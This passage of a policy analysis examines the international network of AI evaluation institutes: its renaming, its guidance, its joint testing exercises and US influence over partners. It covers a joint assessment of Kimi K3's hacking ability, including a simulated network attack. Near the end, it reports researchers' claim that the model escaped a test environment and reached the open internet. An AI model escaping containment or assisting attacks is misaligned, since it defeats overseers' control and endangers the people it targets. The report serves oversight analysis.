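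The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on November 20–21, 2024. The US was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), and the members planned to work on AI-generated content, tests of foundation models and risk assessment. NIST's *FACT SHEET* lists a joint mission statement and more than $11 million for research, which was for safeguards against nonconsensual deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so the officials chairing the network were about to leave office.

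The US center hosted the members again in San Diego in December 2025. There the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, links the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

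No public document shows who pressed for the new name. It was most likely the US, which hosted the meeting and had removed "safety" from its own center's name six months before. The change also fits the US's stated aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the center's participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, in line with Lutnick's instructions.

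Britain also had reasons to want the change. It had dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the Americans did, and the institute had built much of its reputation on measurement. The institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept the word in their names, so they are less likely to have asked for its removal.

### What the network published in 2026

In February the network published the points its members agreed on and the questions they had not settled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are.

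The open questions included whether every test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Members also disagreed about how much to disclose when a full description could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. These questions are more political than the points members agreed on. A government that wants to know whether an AI model could help build a weapon needs a risk model, whereas one that mainly wants to compare products may not.

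Members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. The members therefore began with the part of evaluation that is easiest to standardize. Because the guidance doesn't cover interpretation, two governments could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a score is alarming.

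The guidance deals most directly with differences of method in its section on comparability, which says that evaluators should always score answers the same way but don't always have to obtain them the same way. Suppose two institutes give a model the same 100 problems. The model solves 40 when one institute uses a plain prompt, and 60 when the other adjusts the prompt to suit the model. If both institutes marked the answers by the same rules, 40 may be a fair estimate of what an ordinary user gets, and 60 is closer to what a determined attacker could get. If they also used different marking rules, nobody can tell whether the gap comes from the prompts or the marking.

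UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes three of the papers that members wrote on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as dangerous test data and ways around safeguards. France's INESIA recommended that evaluators with little money first ask whose decision a test could change, then start with light tests. Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it. The members plan to write guidance on agents next.

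### Joint testing exercises

The network held its first joint exercise before the San Francisco meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. Their main finding was that seemingly small differences in testing method could noticeably change the results.

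The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The participants tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the reliability of automated grading, which the participants had people check. They recommended clearer instructions for human graders and translations that fit the local culture.

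The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems of method than on ranking the models, which was sensible for such a new kind of test. It also meant that no member had to endorse an embarrassing result about another member's companies.

The American and British institutes had a closer partnership outside these exercises. According to NIST's news archive, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the models' release in late 2024. Testing unreleased models requires much more trust, because developers have to show two governments a product that their competitors haven't seen.

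### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

Rost argues that the US withdrew from joint testing and that this has made the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal. For this, Rost cites AI Now's statement on the renaming of the British institute in February 2025. The statement came out before Lutnick reorganized the US center, so it can't show what the center did afterwards.

The US has remained in the network. It hosted the 2025 meeting, and NIST announced in February 2026 that the center would continue to promote American interests there. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership as one sign of continuity with Biden's policies. NIST credits the center with founding the network in 2024, although it was still the AI Safety Institute at the time.

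Rost has a point about the network's own exercises, however. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participating members, and only the US is missing. NIST's February announcement doesn't mention either exercise. No public explanation is known. The center may have withdrawn on instructions, or it may have been short of staff during a change of government.

In July 2026 the center again tested a model jointly with the British institute. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Rost's. The US seems to have stayed in the network but skipped its 2025 exercises, and it later resumed joint testing with one trusted partner.

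### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, by July 27. The American and British bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on July 23. They worked quickly and used only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

In the first test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average (CAISI, 2026).

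The second test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the two best |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can succeed but not how often. That result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

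The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The American models were clearly better at hacking in the test, but an ordinary criminal might get more help from Kimi K3, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, so users could run the model on their own machines.

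### Can a partner keep findings public?

The timing of the joint assessment is only weak evidence that the British partner got it published. It appeared about six weeks after officials reportedly told the US center to pause its public reports, but NIST published it on its own website and updated it in August, so the American side evidently had permission. The report was also convenient for the White House because it found a Chinese model well behind American ones.

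UK AISI would probably have published something about Kimi K3 anyway, since it had announced in its comparison of open and closed models that it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public. American officials could have kept the center's name off the findings but could hardly have kept all findings secret. If they knew this, they had little to gain by withholding the findings, and the partnership may have made publication more likely without anyone in Britain having to ask for it.

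Other kinds of findings are easier to suppress.

| Finding that the US center can't publish | Could the British institute publish its own? |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability of a Chinese model with public weights | Yes |
| Propaganda or censorship in the same model | Perhaps, but ministers excluded freedom of speech from its work |
| Dangerous ability of an unreleased American model | Only if the developer gives access, which Washington can discourage |
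| Results of classified American tests | No |

British publication is therefore least dependable for unreleased American models, about which outsiders have few other sources. It also leaves a gap on propaganda.

Legislators can at least use published findings. In an August letter to Lutnick from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna quoted the joint finding about Kimi K3's safeguards and asked what the department would do about it. He also cited an August report by security researchers that the model had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Fire-alarm oversight depends on facts like these, which a foreign partner can supply, although it can't compel Lutnick to reply.

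### Do partners follow the strongest member?

On a less generous view, the partners mostly follow Washington. Axios (2025) reported Britain's plan to replace "safety" with "security" the same week that Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. The US center changed its name in June, and the network followed in December. The network's guidance builds mainly on a NIST draft. In its February announcement, NIST says the members' agreement reflects the center's own work, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

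American control over access is stronger evidence. Axios reported that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models covered foreign governments as well as companies. The EU spent several weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a justification for the request: "because they're American companies". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 to this request, but Anthropic reportedly gave the UK AI Security Institute no explanation, so the company may have had other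 reasons.

The US reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

This influence has limits. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the summit in February that the US totally rejects global governance of AI, yet Britain is still pursuing international standards for advanced AI. The EU began enforcing its rules on American developers in August. Which member is strongest also depends on the measure. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the European think tank CFG, suggests that differences in funding may affect each member's influence,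 and Britain leads on funding. The US has the models, and its power over partners seems greatest when they need access to one.

Ministers in several countries wanted AI investment and worried about cyberattacks, so they could also have chosen similar names without American pressure. If Washington objected to a test and a partner dropped it despite wanting to run it, that would be a clearer sign that the partner was following the American lead. The interrupted British tests come close, but the institute had to stop because it lost access to the models.

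### How the network differs from an international organization

In the international organizations that Nielson and Tierney studied, such as the World Bank, member states delegate tasks to a separate staff with its own budget. The network has no known secretariat of this kind, and its members' institutes do the work. So there is little for the members to control together, and the network can't enforce the points they agreed on. Members endorsed transparent evaluation in February, but officials reportedly stopped most American publication in June, and no partner is known to have punished the US center for it.

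The British institute, which coordinates the network, is the closest thing the network has to an agent. It arranges work on behalf of the other nine members, who could presumably give the job to someone else, so they may be a weak collective principal for this one role. But the institute also answers to a prime minister who wants international standards that the US opposes. If he asked it to use the network to promote them, it would have to disappoint either him or the US, the network's most powerful member.
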